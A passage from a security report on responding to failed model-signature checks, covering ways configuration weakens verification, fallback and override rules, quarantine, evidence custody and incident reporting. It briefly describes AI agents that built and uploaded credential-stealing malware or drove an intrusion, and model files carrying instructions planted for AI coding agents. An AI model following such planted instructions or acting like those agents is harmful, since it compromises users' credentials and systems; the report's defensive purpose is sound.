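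The model server keeps running. It can finish requests it has already accepted, and it may still answer clients that hold an open connection or contact the pod directly. A server that collects jobs from a queue doesn't depend on readiness, so it would keep processing them with the suspect model. If all the replicas read from one shared disk and a file on it changes, they will become unready within roughly one checking cycle, and the whole service will stop.

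An altered file can go undetected for longer than the configured interval between checks. The README recommends longer intervals for production and gives ten minutes and one hour as examples. At the speed of Kliukovkin's disk, reading a 140-gigabyte model takes about 20 minutes. Suppose a ten-minute interval starts when each check ends, and someone alters a file just after the verifier has read it. The current check could take up to 20 more minutes, followed by the 10-minute pause and another 20-minute check. The altered file could stay on disk for about 50 minutes before the pod becomes unready.

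Continuous mode may not block the first start, so this is also worth testing. Kubernetes starts the main program once the sidecar has started, or has passed a startup probe if one is configured. It doesn't wait for the sidecar to be ready. The README mentions a readiness probe but no startup probe. Without a startup probe, the server could load a bad model before the first check ends. The server would get no routed traffic, but weights in the pickle format can run code as soon as it loads them.

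| Mechanism | A new pod whose model fails | A pod that is already serving |
|---|---|---|
| KServe proposal, enforce mode | never starts serving | no new check |
| KServe proposal, warn mode | serves normally and raises an alert | no new check |
| Sigstore operator, init container | does not start | no new check |
| Sigstore operator, continuous mode | gets no routed requests, but may load the model | gets no new routed requests after a failed check, but keeps running |

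Google Cloud's *Use the Sigstore signature check* describes a comparable preview feature that repeatedly checks the signatures of container images in running pods. The check doesn't cover separate model files.

The operator is still a proof of concept, according to its README. Red Hat ships a version as a Technology Preview, a category of features it does not recommend for production. The operator's custom resource has no status fields, so staff have to check pod logs and readiness states for results.

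### How settings can weaken the check

The operator checks only pods that carry the label when Kubernetes creates them, so the simplest way to bypass it is to leave the label off. Adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. A different label on a namespace makes the operator ignore every pod in it. Sigstore uses that label on the operator's own namespace, but anyone with permission to label another namespace could exempt that one too.

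Sigstore's check also lets staff exclude particular paths, exclude Git files or accept all unsigned files, which is useful for harmless unsigned files such as logs and Git data. Staff can set these options for a whole group of pods or in an annotation (a short configuration note) on a single pod, and the pod's annotation takes precedence.

Suppose an attacker leaves the toy model's three files alone and adds a fourth, a new chat template. With the default settings, the check fails because the manifest doesn't list the new file. If the pod's annotation allows unsigned files, the check passes. The new template can then take effect, because Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, uses a separate template file instead of the template in the tokenizer's configuration. The attacker has then changed the model's input without altering a signed file, and the log still shows that all checks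 passed.

Anyone who can edit the pod's description can make this change, including an engineer trying to clear an error, so the check can be overridden without approval. GKM, a Kubernetes tool that distributes code for graphics processors, is stricter. Its admission step verifies the image and fixes the hash, and users can't override the hash afterwards. An organisation that uses Sigstore's operator could get closer to this by adding an admission rule that rejects model-serving pods without the label and allows ignore annotations only from an approved list.

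The operator depends on a webhook, a service that Kubernetes calls whenever it creates a pod. If the webhook doesn't answer, Kubernetes either refuses the pod or creates it without the added check, depending on which setting the installer chose. The second setting makes the system fail open, however strict the verifier is.

### Replicas that are already serving

Of these mechanisms, only continuous mode does anything about replicas that loaded the model earlier. No published procedure seems to cover what to do with those replicas, so the rules here are inferred from what the checks can show.

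Replicas that are already running may have loaded the files that failed the check. Suppose four replicas started on Monday, and on Thursday a fifth downloads the same version and fails the check on its configuration file. If the organisation recorded that the first four passed on Monday and still accepts the same manifest, they loaded the correct file and can keep serving during the investigation. If nobody checked them, they may have been using the altered file since Monday. They should then stop taking requests as soon as a fallback is ready, or immediately if the model can do serious harm.

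A verifier error on Thursday doesn't undermine Monday's passes, but doubt about the signer makes all five replicas suspect, because a pass proves little if the signing key may have been stolen.

Staff should also pause updates and automatic scaling for the service, so that Kubernetes doesn't replace sound replicas with suspect ones. Replicas can still reload during the pause, and Kliukovkin points out that Kubernetes does not repeat the init containers when only the main program in a pod restarts. A replica with good weights in memory could crash and reload an altered file from disk without a new check, so a restarted replica needs to be checked again before it counts as sound. If a replica has to stop serving, removing it from traffic is better than deleting it, because deletion can destroy files that investigators need.

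Keeping the old replicas works only temporarily. Enforce mode blocks replacements for any that are lost to hardware faults or maintenance, so the service slowly loses capacity.

### Limits on automatic retries

Kubernetes usually retries a failed init container, waiting longer between attempts but setting no fixed limit on their number. Retrying works for a brief network fault but not for a signature that doesn't exist, as the thousands of failed OpenShift requests showed. Retries are also slow for large models. If each attempt downloads 140 gigabytes again at the speed Kliukovkin measured, three attempts take nearly two hours. Twenty replicas retrying together would request 2.8 terabytes in each round.

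That much traffic can cause failures. Red Hat added retries to Conforma, its policy-checking tool, after an image registry began rejecting requests for being too frequent. Those rejections could make verification fail. Retrying is a suitable response to this problem as long as the wait between attempts gets longer each time.

The limits below are suggestions, inferred from the usual causes of each kind of failure.

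| Verifier's result | Automatic retries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier error | several over about 15 minutes, with growing pauses | network faults and rate limits often clear |
| Changed or missing file | one fresh download into a new folder | the first transfer may have stopped early |
| Extra file | none | somebody has to find out where the file came from |
| No signature | one attempt to fetch it from the producer | a copying tool may have left it behind |
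| Invalid signature or wrong signer | none | the same files and settings will give the same result |

After the last attempt fails, the system should stop and alert a person. It should also keep the first copy, which a retry into the same folder would probably overwrite. If the second copy passes, the service can start with it, but the investigation should stay open until someone has compared the two copies, since the Codecov attack could also have produced a failed check followed by a passing one.

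### The case for availability

If the serving system fails closed, any fault in the signing system can cause an outage even when nothing is wrong with the model, and there have been many such faults. Red Hat, for example, had to fix a file whose wrong permissions stopped verification tools from loading their trust root. Its release notes also list a problem in which replacing a timestamp service's certificates makes verification fail, with no fix or workaround.

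A team can have good reason to warn about failed checks instead of blocking the images. The container images for NVSentinel, a tool for handling faults in GPU clusters, carry valid build records in version 0.3 of a Sigstore format. The cluster's admission software could read only versions 0.1 and 0.2, so enforcing the policy would have blocked sound images. The project set the policy to warn, which let all images start, and planned to enforce it later. Staff could still verify the images by hand.

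With the invented figures from the earlier Bayes example, serving a model after a failed check has an expected cost of about $10,000. If each refusal causes a two-hour outage that costs $50,000, failing closed is five times as expensive as failing open, so availability can be a serious reason to fail open.

The odds of an attack don't stay fixed. Once attackers learn that a service starts unsigned models, they can delete signatures whenever they like. An average over all failures also hides the dangerous ones. In the case of the template with a few new lines, the probability of attack was 20 per cent and the expected harm was $200,000. But the most practical answer is to make refusing to start the model cheaper. If an earlier version takes over quickly and the interruption costs $500, failing closed is clearly better even when the odds of an attack are 1 in 100.

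How quickly the system can fall back depends on where that earlier version is stored. Kliukovkin found that a server could give its first prediction 11.7 seconds after starting when a 140-gigabyte model was already on the machine as a mounted container image. Downloading the same amount from object storage took 40.7 minutes. The tests used a tiny working model padded with random data, so a real language model would need extra time to load its weights onto graphics processors. Still, a last known good version already on the machines is a far better fallback than one in remote storage.

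The fallback version needs its own pinned hash and a record that it passed the check. It should not depend on the storage or signing identity that is now in doubt. An attacker might cause a failure to make the service revert to an older version with a known weakness, so staff should choose the fallback in advance and withdraw it if they discover a serious flaw.

### Where an outage is dangerous

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort brain scans so that radiologists see suspected bleeding first. If the model stops, radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed may wait longer. Serving a tampered model could be worse, because it might put that patient's scan at the bottom of the list.

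The system should first fall back to the last known good version. If that isn't available, the hospital needs a manual procedure, such as having a radiologist glance through all new scans every ten minutes. Staff should practise it, because a written plan is of little use if nobody is free to carry it out at night. The model that failed its check is a last resort, to be used only if both alternatives would put patients at greater risk. These steps are inferred from general principles of safe fallback, not taken from a published hospital standard.

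### Rules for an override

An override is a recorded, authorised decision to serve a model despite an integrity failure. The sources on model signing contain no rules for granting one, though Kliukovkin's limit on who may change a namespace's policy is a useful starting point. The other rules here are inferences.

Two people should agree to any override of the check. One is responsible for the service and can judge the harm of an outage, and the other is responsible for security and did not deploy the model. The engineer on call can ask for an override but shouldn't grant it alone, since that person is usually under the most pressure to restore service. Both roles need deputies who can answer at night, or staff will find an unofficial way around the check.

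The override should cover one model and the exact hashes of its current files. Switching a whole namespace to warn mode is too broad, because it would let through every other model there and any further change to this one. The override should expire automatically within hours rather than weeks, and the system should then fail closed again. Extending it needs a new decision based on what the investigation has found.

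For the hospital, the record might look like this invented example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | config.json does not match the manifest; expected hash 3fa8826b, found e01b57c4 |
| What staff know | one number differs; the weights and all other files match; cause unknown |
| Why serve it | the hospital has withdrawn the previous version because of a flaw; no radiologist is free for manual sorting until 06:00 |
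| Approved by | duty clinical lead and duty security officer, both named |
| Period | 22:40 to 06:00, ending automatically |
| Extra precautions | radiologists know that the order may be wrong; one of them reviews the lowest-ranked scans every hour |
| Evidence | the verifier's full output and an untouched copy of the files |

Some failures should rule out an override, including any sign of deliberate tampering, a signature from an unknown party, and altered files that can run code when the server loads them. For other failures, a person should look at which files differ before anyone grants an override. If the verifier crashed and the organisation has no pinned hashes to compare, nobody knows whether any file differs, so the hospital would have to rely on its manual procedure until the check runs again.

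## How should the suspect model be quarantined and the evidence preserved?

Quarantine means keeping the suspect files and machines unchanged and out of use while staff investigate. Staff can easily break quarantine by downloading the model again into the same folder, which is the quickest way to restore service but overwrites the copy that failed.

The failed copy is usually the best evidence. In the toy model, comparing the failed configuration file with the signed one shows 4097 where 4096 should be, and the failed file's modification time may be a clue to whether a program saved the file or the disk corrupted it. If a fresh download replaces the failed file, the check passes, but nobody can tell whether a disk fault or an edit changed the number.

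The model on the hub may also have changed in the meantime. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) covers two malicious models that malspark's researchers found on Hugging Face. On 26 November 2026, the publisher added the trigger that started the malware. Earlier copies contained the malware but not the trigger, so someone who replaced an early copy with a later one would have been studying a different file.

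ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), the international standard for handling digital evidence, defines spoliation as making or allowing a change to evidence that "diminishes its evidential value". The standard reserves "tampering" for deliberate changes, so a well-meaning engineer can commit spoliation, as can a team that leaves automatic retries running.

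### The steps, in order

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* tells investigators to rank sources of evidence by their likely value, how soon they will disappear and how much work they take to collect. The guide dates from 2006, long before model signing, so the steps below combine its rules with inferences about how model servers behave.

1. Stop new loads of the failed files everywhere, since each load may add another machine to the investigation. The block should name hashes, because the same file can sit under several names. In the toy example, staff would block the altered configuration file (e01b57c4) but not the weights, which the genuine release also needs. If the signature is missing or comes from the wrong party, every file is in doubt and the block should cover them all. Admission software can enforce this for container images, but for loose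 files staff have to withdraw read access to the storage address.

2. Prevent deletion and overwriting. Kubernetes normally keeps the logs of only a container's current and previous runs, so a few retries can erase the first error. Deleting a pod usually deletes its temporary files, and a server that runs short of disk space removes unused images by itself. Staff should stop the retries, pause clean-up jobs and expiry rules, and lock the storage against changes. *Calm Before the Storm* (2014) warns that in a cloud either a user or the provider can destroy evidence quickly unless the investigator takes control of the service.

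3. Copy the evidence, starting with whatever will vanish first. That usually means the verifier's full output and the recent logs, then the small files, then the weights. The copy should include the signature file with its manifest, the verifier's version and settings, the expected signer, and the trust root as it stood at the time. Sigstore updates its trust root automatically, so the same command could give a different result next week even though nobody has touched the model.

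4. Hash the copies. NIST's sequence is to hash the original, copy it, hash the copy, and then hash the original again to show that copying didn't alter it. The results belong on write-once media or on paper in a safe place. The guide names MD5 and SHA-1, but researchers have since learned to construct different files with the same hash under either, so SHA-256 is a better choice.

5. Record who handled the evidence, what they did and when. Otherwise nobody can later rule out that a member of staff caused the difference.

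The hash in step 4 proves only that the evidence hasn't changed since collection. It should also match the wrong hash the verifier reported. If it doesn't, either someone changed the file after the check or the disk returns different data on different reads.

For most failures, copying the files and recording their sizes, owners and timestamps is enough. If someone may face prosecution or disciplinary action, NIST recommends a bit-for-bit image of the whole disk, which also captures deleted files and preserves timestamps that ordinary copying can change. It advises against imaging a whole disk while the system is running, because the contents keep changing. On a cloud server, a snapshot of the disk is probably the nearest equivalent.

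When a check fails, staff may not know whether it will ever matter in court. NIST's rule in that case is to preserve the evidence by default.

### Chain of custody

*Cloud Forensics* (2013) defines a chain of custody as a verifiable log of where evidence has been and who has held it, from collection until it reaches a court. NIST suggests making one person the evidence custodian, solely responsible for labelling each item and recording each action. It also recommends keeping two copies, a master that stays untouched and a working copy that analysts can replace if they damage it.

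For the toy model, the log might begin like this:

| Time (UTC) | Person | Action | Hash of config.json |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:14 | none (automatic check) | verifier rejected the model on node 5 | expected 3fa8826b, found e01b57c4 |
| 22:19 | duty engineer | blocked the altered file; stopped retries and clean-up jobs | not measured |
| 22:31 | duty engineer | copied the model folder, logs, settings and trust root to the evidence store | e01b57c4 on the original before and after, and on the copy |
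| 22:50 | evidence custodian | took over the master copy and removed the engineer's access | e01b57c4 |
| 09:10 | analyst | received a working copy | e01b57c4 |

An organisation cannot physically lock away a disk in the cloud. *Cloud Forensics* points out that several people may have access to the evidence and that investigators depend on the provider to obtain it. A reasonable substitute for physical custody is a separate storage account that only the custodian can write to, with its own access log. Few people should have read access, because a model server's logs may contain users' private messages. NIST's *Incident Response* page now lists newer guides on cloud forensics and evidence preservation. An organisation that expects to go to court should start with those guides and a lawyer.

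### When the machine is suspect too

Quarantining the files is normally enough if the check stopped the server from loading anything. But if something loaded the model before the check or despite it, code in the folder may already have run.

In November 2026 the security company JFrog described such code in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. On 24 November an AI agent uploaded what looked like a small Llama model to Hugging Face. The files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. If a user loaded the model with a setting that lets a repository run its own code, the program started before the software read any weights. It collected the passwords and keys available to the process and the token that identifies a workload to Kubernetes.

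The agent's own machine was the first to run the program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, a test run exposed the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of another victim.

No signature check failed in this case, and the known damage was very small. But if a server loads a bad model and shuts down a minute later, its keys may already have been stolen. The program also sent its data to a repository on Hugging Face itself, so a machine may be compromised even if its network log shows connections only to a familiar model hub.

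Downloading a file is much less dangerous than running it. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* reported that a fake copy of an OpenAI model had more than 200,000 downloads and that its loading script installed password-stealing software. The report's first recommendations are for people who had downloaded the repository and run one of its scripts.

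The table turns this distinction into a rule, which is an inference from these cases.

| What happened | What to quarantine |
|---|---|
| The check stopped the server before it loaded the files | the files |
| Something loaded the files, and all of them are plain data | the files, plus the machine until someone has read the templates and settings |
| Something loaded files that can run code, such as scripts or pickle weights | the files, the machine and every credential it could read |
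| Nobody knows whether anything loaded the files | the same as if something had |

Staff should also ask whether the suspect model was loaded anywhere other than the production servers. Warn mode and overrides both allow a failed model to load by design, and an engineer may have tried the model on a laptop before anyone ran the check.

Staff should disconnect a suspect machine from the network but leave it switched on, because shutting it down erases whatever is in memory. In Kubernetes, they can cordon the server, which stops new pods from starting there. They shouldn't drain it, the usual next step in maintenance, because draining removes the existing pods and their temporary files. NIST warns that taking a critical system offline for hours to copy its disks can be expensive, so a busy service may need a spare machine first.

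Staff should replace credentials without waiting for the evidence to be copied, since a thief can use a stolen key from anywhere. They should work from a different machine and replace every credential the process could read, even those with no sign of misuse. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists isolating systems, returning to an earlier model and replacing keys among its responses.

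A passing check on a model also doesn't show that the machine holding it is uncompromised. In July 2026 an intruder stole cloud and internal credentials from Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company saw no evidence that the attacker had altered its public models, so hash checks on them would probably have passed throughout the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) traces how the attacking agent moved from one system to another.

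### Copies that are easy to miss

Blocking one storage address leaves other copies in use. These are the likeliest places to find them:

| Location | Why staff miss it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cache on each server | the files remain after the pod has gone, and a new pod may reuse them | block reuse, then hash them |
| Registry mirror | it can keep delivering a model after the main registry has blocked it | block the hash there too |
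| Other regions | automatic replication may have copied the bad file, or may be about to overwrite a good one | pause replication and compare the regions |
| Backups and snapshots | a routine restore could bring the model back months later | label them as suspect and suspend their deletion dates |
| Laptops and test systems | nobody lists them as places that serve models | ask the teams and search download logs |
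| Derived models | their hashes differ from the original's | search build records for the suspect model as an input |

Old copies can be dangerous, but they can also help date the change. If Monday's backup has the right hash and Tuesday's doesn't, the file changed between the two backups.

Derived models need a different kind of search. If someone quantized the toy model after its configuration changed, the conversion program probably wrote 4097 into the new file. Staff can find that file only through a record of which model went into which conversion.

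File names don't show whether the contents are intact either. Hugging Face's download cache names each stored file after an identifier from the hub, often a hash. The name stays the same even if the contents later change, so staff have to recompute the hash.

### Inspecting the files without loading them

Most of the useful inspection work is reading files, so the inspection machine should have a read-only working copy of the model, no network connection and no credentials an attacker could use.

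An analyst can start by comparing file names, sizes and hashes with the manifest, then open any changed text files, such as settings, templates and scripts, in a plain editor. It's important to read templates without testing them, because JFrog's November case also included a template that tried to run code, and not every server blocks this.

If the weights are in a pickle file, a disassembler such as Python's pickletools can list the instructions inside without running them. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed as a safer alternative, stores only data. Each file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of every tensor (a block of weights), and a short script can read the header without reading the rest of the file.

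The positions show where the last tensor should end, so the analyst can also check whether the file continues past that point. GGUF files contain a similar list. In the two malicious GGUF models from the start of this section, the malware was after the last tensor. The programs that run models never read that part of the file, and an inspection that covers only the weights would miss the malware.

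Automatic scanners help, but a clean scan is weak evidence of safety. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports that Hugging Face scans every file for malware and unsafe pickle code, yet it also describes a malicious model on the site. The second model in JFrog's November case had no weights, so there was no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

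Investigators can learn a lot by reading files without running them. HiddenLayer examined the publicly accessible repositories connected with the July intrusion without running anything it recovered. But investigators need a controlled test, during the search for the cause, to see how altered weights change a model's answers.

An organisation that plans to use an AI assistant for this work should test it in advance. Axios reports that when Hugging Face first tried to use frontier models to analyse the July attack, their safety guardrails blocked the work, and the company switched to GLM, an open model. The assistant shouldn't have permission to run commands, because suspect files may contain instructions meant for it. According to ThreatRoundup, three of the five malicious models that malspark found contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

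### What to keep when each copy is 140 gigabytes

At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a 140-gigabyte copy costs $2.80 a month, and storing copies from 20 servers costs $56 a month. Time is a bigger problem than storage, because each server needs about 20 minutes to read its copy at the speed of Kliukovkin's disk, and all 20 copies have to cross the network while the service is already short of capacity.

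Staff can store much less data by hashing the files on every server and keeping one full copy of each distinct version. Suppose 17 of the 20 servers hold the correct files, two have the same altered configuration file, and one has damaged weights. Staff would keep one complete correct set, the damaged weights and the altered configuration file, which come to about 280 gigabytes, a tenth of the data on all 20 servers. The duplicates would add only details such as file times, which a short listing from each server preserves.

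To store the damaged weights in even less space, software can divide the file into 140,000 one-megabyte portions and hash each one, which produces only about 4.5 megabytes of hashes. Staff then keep only the portions that differ from the correct file and record their positions. Before deleting the rest, they should rebuild the failed file from the saved portions and the correct file, and confirm that its hash matches the one that failed the check. This works well when only a few bits have flipped. If somebody converted the weights or inserted data near the start, nearly every portion will differ, and keeping the whole file is simpler.

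Hashing a random sample of portions is a poor substitute for hashing all of them. If an attacker changed one portion, staff who check 1 per cent of the portions have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Sampling makes more sense for choosing which servers get a full disk image, for example two of the 17 whose files all match.

On some machines, a hash can't replace the copy itself. An intruder who controls a server could make it report any hash, so staff should attach a snapshot of its disk to a clean machine and compute the hashes there. A failing disk may give a different hash on each read, in which case the disk itself is evidence. NIST accepts that investigators sometimes have to prioritize because they can't collect every source, but its guide doesn't say that a hash can stand in for the original. If a case may end in court, a lawyer should approve the plan before anyone deletes a duplicate.

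## Who decides, who must be told, and by when?

Once an engineer has blocked the failed files and copied the evidence, somebody still has to decide whether the failure is a security incident, whether to stop replicas that are already serving, and whom to tell outside the team. Unless the organisation has settled in advance who makes these decisions, the engineer on call will probably make them alone.

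### What the general guides settle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide to the subject, distinguishes adverse events from incidents. An adverse event has negative consequences, whatever caused it. An incident actually or imminently endangers a system or its information "without lawful authority", or breaks a law or a security policy. A failed check starts out as an adverse event. If the cause was a flipped bit on a disk, the failure probably never becomes an incident. If an intruder put an altered model in storage, it is an incident even if no server loaded the file.

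The guide gives few step-by-step instructions because technical details change too often for a fixed publication. Instead, Nelson and colleagues want each organisation to write down its criteria for declaring an incident and which roles may disconnect or shut down systems. Senior leaders may keep that decision for critical services. The guide also suggests naming a lead for each incident and says staff should handle incidents in order of risk rather than arrival. The risk depends on factors such as how important the system is, how far an attacker seems to have got and how easily the organisation can recover.

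The incident framework from the Coalition for Secure AI goes further and assigns the tasks. It offers this table as an example for organisations to adapt, where "accountable" means having the final authority:

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | accountable | does the work | informed | informed |
| Investigate | consulted | accountable, and does the work | informed | informed |
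| Take the model offline | accountable | does the work | consulted | informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | consulted | informed | accountable | does the work |
| Write the final review | accountable | does the work | consulted | consulted |

The incident commander therefore has the final say on declaring an incident and on taking a model offline. For a failed signature, the table probably needs some changes. The engineer runs the investigation and answers for it, but may have caused the mismatch by editing a file. The lawyers hear about an incident only when someone declares it, although some legal deadlines are 24 hours or less. The table also has no column for the service owner, who knows best how much damage an outage would do.

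Under the framework, organisations should decide for themselves who may put new weights into production and how soon to disclose a supply-chain compromise. Its six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input), two kinds of attack on an AI agent's memory, poisoned search data and the theft of cloud credentials. None covers a failed model signature. The closest is the training-data playbook, labelled "model-integrity". It scans a dataset for anomalies and sends the scores to a person for review, but never compares a model file with an expected hash.

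### A severity scale for failed checks

There seems to be no published severity scale for this event, so the one below was made for this report. Severity depends on the kind of failure, whether the model served traffic, what the model could do and how many systems share it. The time limits are judgements that each organisation should adjust.

| Level | When it applies | Owner | Time limit | Moves up if |
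|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing loaded the files, and a harmless cause is likely, such as an incomplete download, a verifier error or a signature lost in copying | engineer on call | explain the failure within 24 hours | the time runs out, or a second system fails in the same way |
| 2 | nothing loaded the files, but a file changed without explanation, the signer is unexpected or several systems fail | duty security officer | respond within 1 hour; decide within 8 hours whether an attack is likely | the time runs out, an attack looks likely, or something did load the files |
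| 3 | something loaded the files, an override is in force, or an attack is likely | incident lead, with a lawyer | respond within 15 minutes; decide within 1 hour whether to stop running replicas | the model served users and could do serious harm, or the attacker reached other systems |
| 4 | a suspect model that could do serious harm served users, or the attack extends beyond one model | senior executive, advised by the incident lead | respond at once; review every 4 hours | there is no higher level |

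What a model can do matters most once a system has loaded it. The same changed template might cause a failed check for a model that drafts internal newsletters and for one that can send payments. If both models had served users for a day, the first incident would be level 3 and the second level 4. Shared storage matters even when every server refused the files, because 20 services that load from the same address have probably all had the same problem.

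Most failures should stay at level 1. An organisation with 300 model deliveries a month would see about three harmless failures at the invented rate used earlier, 1 in 100. If a security officer were woken for each one, the officer would soon start ignoring the calls. Nelson and colleagues also say staff should consider known false positives before declaring an incident.

Escalation should happen automatically when a time limit passes. If nobody has explained a level 1 failure after 24 hours, the paging system should call the security officer. Moving a failure down a level should require a written reason from its current owner. Otherwise, the quickest way to meet a deadline would be to reclassify the failure.

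In the hospital example, the verifier rejects the altered configuration file at 22:14. One number differs and nobody knows why, so the failure starts at level 2 and the duty security officer has until 23:14 to respond. At 22:40 the hospital grants an override and begins serving the model. The failure moves to level 4 because the model is now serving users and could do serious harm. A senior executive should hear about it that night, even though the override followed the rules and the cause may be a faulty disk.

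### Why someone else should clear the failure

A delay directly affects the person who wants the release, while users would bear much of the harm from a tampered model. Most failed checks come from faults rather than tampering, so an engineer who clears every one will nearly always be right and may wrongly conclude that clearing them is safe. Someone with a deadline can also usually find an innocent explanation.

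Separating the two roles also improves security. An attacker who has stolen one engineer's login could upload an altered model and then mark the failed check as harmless. If someone who did not deploy the model must clear the check, the attacker has to compromise two accounts.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires companies that sign its safety chapter to separate responsibilities in a similar way. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If an organisation applied this to a failed check, the release manager would own the risk and someone responsible for assurance would clear the failure. That application is an inference, and the code doesn't bind a company that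 only runs somebody else's model.

Separation is harder in a small team. The engineer who prepared the release often knows the model best, and in a team of three there may be nobody independent. The engineer can still collect the evidence and propose an explanation, but a second person needs to confirm that explanation with something the engineer didn't produce, for example by running the verifier on another machine with a manifest fetched directly from the producer. The second person can come from outside the team, since Nelson and colleagues accept that incident handlers may work on contract or come from a parent organisation or a business partner.

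At level 1, a written rule can sometimes replace the second person. If the rejected weights file was empty and a fresh copy passes, the decision requires little judgement that could be distorted by deadline pressure.

### Telling the producer and the hub

The producer may be the only party that can confirm whether an unfamiliar hash belongs to a genuine release. But many failures start on the customer's side, and a producer can do little about one broken download, so it makes sense to keep the original copy and download the files again on a second machine before contacting the producer. If both downloads have the same wrong hash, a random transfer fault is very unlikely, and the organisation should contact the producer that day.

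A valid signature from an unexpected signer justifies contacting the producer at once. So does a file with new code that nobody can explain, or a correctly signed version that the producer has never announced, which could mean someone else is using the producer's signing identity. No published rule seems to set a deadline for this, but a quick report can matter a great deal. Codecov, for example, repaired its altered script on the day a customer emailed about the mismatch.

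An email like that helps only if somebody reads it. Nelson and colleagues want every organisation to have a way for outsiders to report possible incidents and to take those reports seriously. A model producer could provide a reporting channel by publishing a security email address next to its signing identity.

If a hub is hosting the altered copy, the organisation should tell the hub too. The hub can disable a repository even when the producer can't, for example because an attacker has taken over the producer's account or set up a lookalike. Staff shouldn't report the problem only through the model's own page, because the attacker might be reading the messages there. The security contact on the producer's main website, or a person named in the contract, is a better choice.

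A useful report includes:

- the model's name, version and download address, and the time of the download
- the expected hash and the hash found for each file that differs
- the signer named in the certificate, if there is one
- the verifier's version and full output
- whether a second machine gave the same result

The report should leave out users' prompts and other personal data, which the Coalition for Secure AI wants organisations to remove before sharing incident information. The bad file's hash is especially useful to other organisations because they can search their own systems for it without receiving the file. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center where organisations can exchange these details.

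An organisation that has made and distributed a derived model is also a producer. It has to warn its recipients itself, since the original producer probably doesn't know who they are. Contracts may set deadlines for telling customers, and these can apply even when no law does.

### When the law requires a report

A failed signature does not by itself trigger any of the main reporting laws. The duty to report depends on what kind of organisation is involved and what harm has happened or could happen. Suppose an attacker takes over a producer's account on a model hub and adds a script to the toy model that copies any credentials it can read. One customer's check blocks the model before anything loads. Another customer uses warn mode, so the model serves users for three days, with the script running, before someone reads the alert.

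Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The provider is usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name. A serious incident directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

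Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, gives the deadlines for reporting an incident. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if the incident involves a death, and 2 days if it involves critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Overwriting the failed copy with a fresh download could therefore create a legal problem as well as destroy evidence.

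Sources give different dates for when this duty begins. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the amended text, Article 73 still applies from August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the rules that define high-risk systems start on the later dates. Until then, the duty probably applies to nobody, so the central bank's dates are the ones to plan for. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments generally cover listed systems that reach the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

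The blocked model has harmed nobody, so it would not be reportable even after 2027. The model that served for three days would be reportable only if it led to one of the listed harms. If refusing a model causes an outage that indirectly leads to serious harm, the outage itself might count as a serious incident. For medical devices such as the hospital's brain-scan model, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to patients comes under separate medical device rules.

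Under Article 26, a customer that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty also starts on the later dates.

**The EU code of practice.** The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the European Commission, covers the few general-purpose models that the EU AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Following it is voluntary. A provider can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

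According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the GPAI Code of Practice's deadlines for a first report range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code also sets 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as theft of its weights, and 10 days for a death. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

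Under the code, these duties fall on the model's producer, and customers have none. If the toy model were one of these large models, its producer would have to decide whether the takeover of its hub account was a serious cybersecurity breach. The answer wouldn't depend on whether a particular customer blocked the file.

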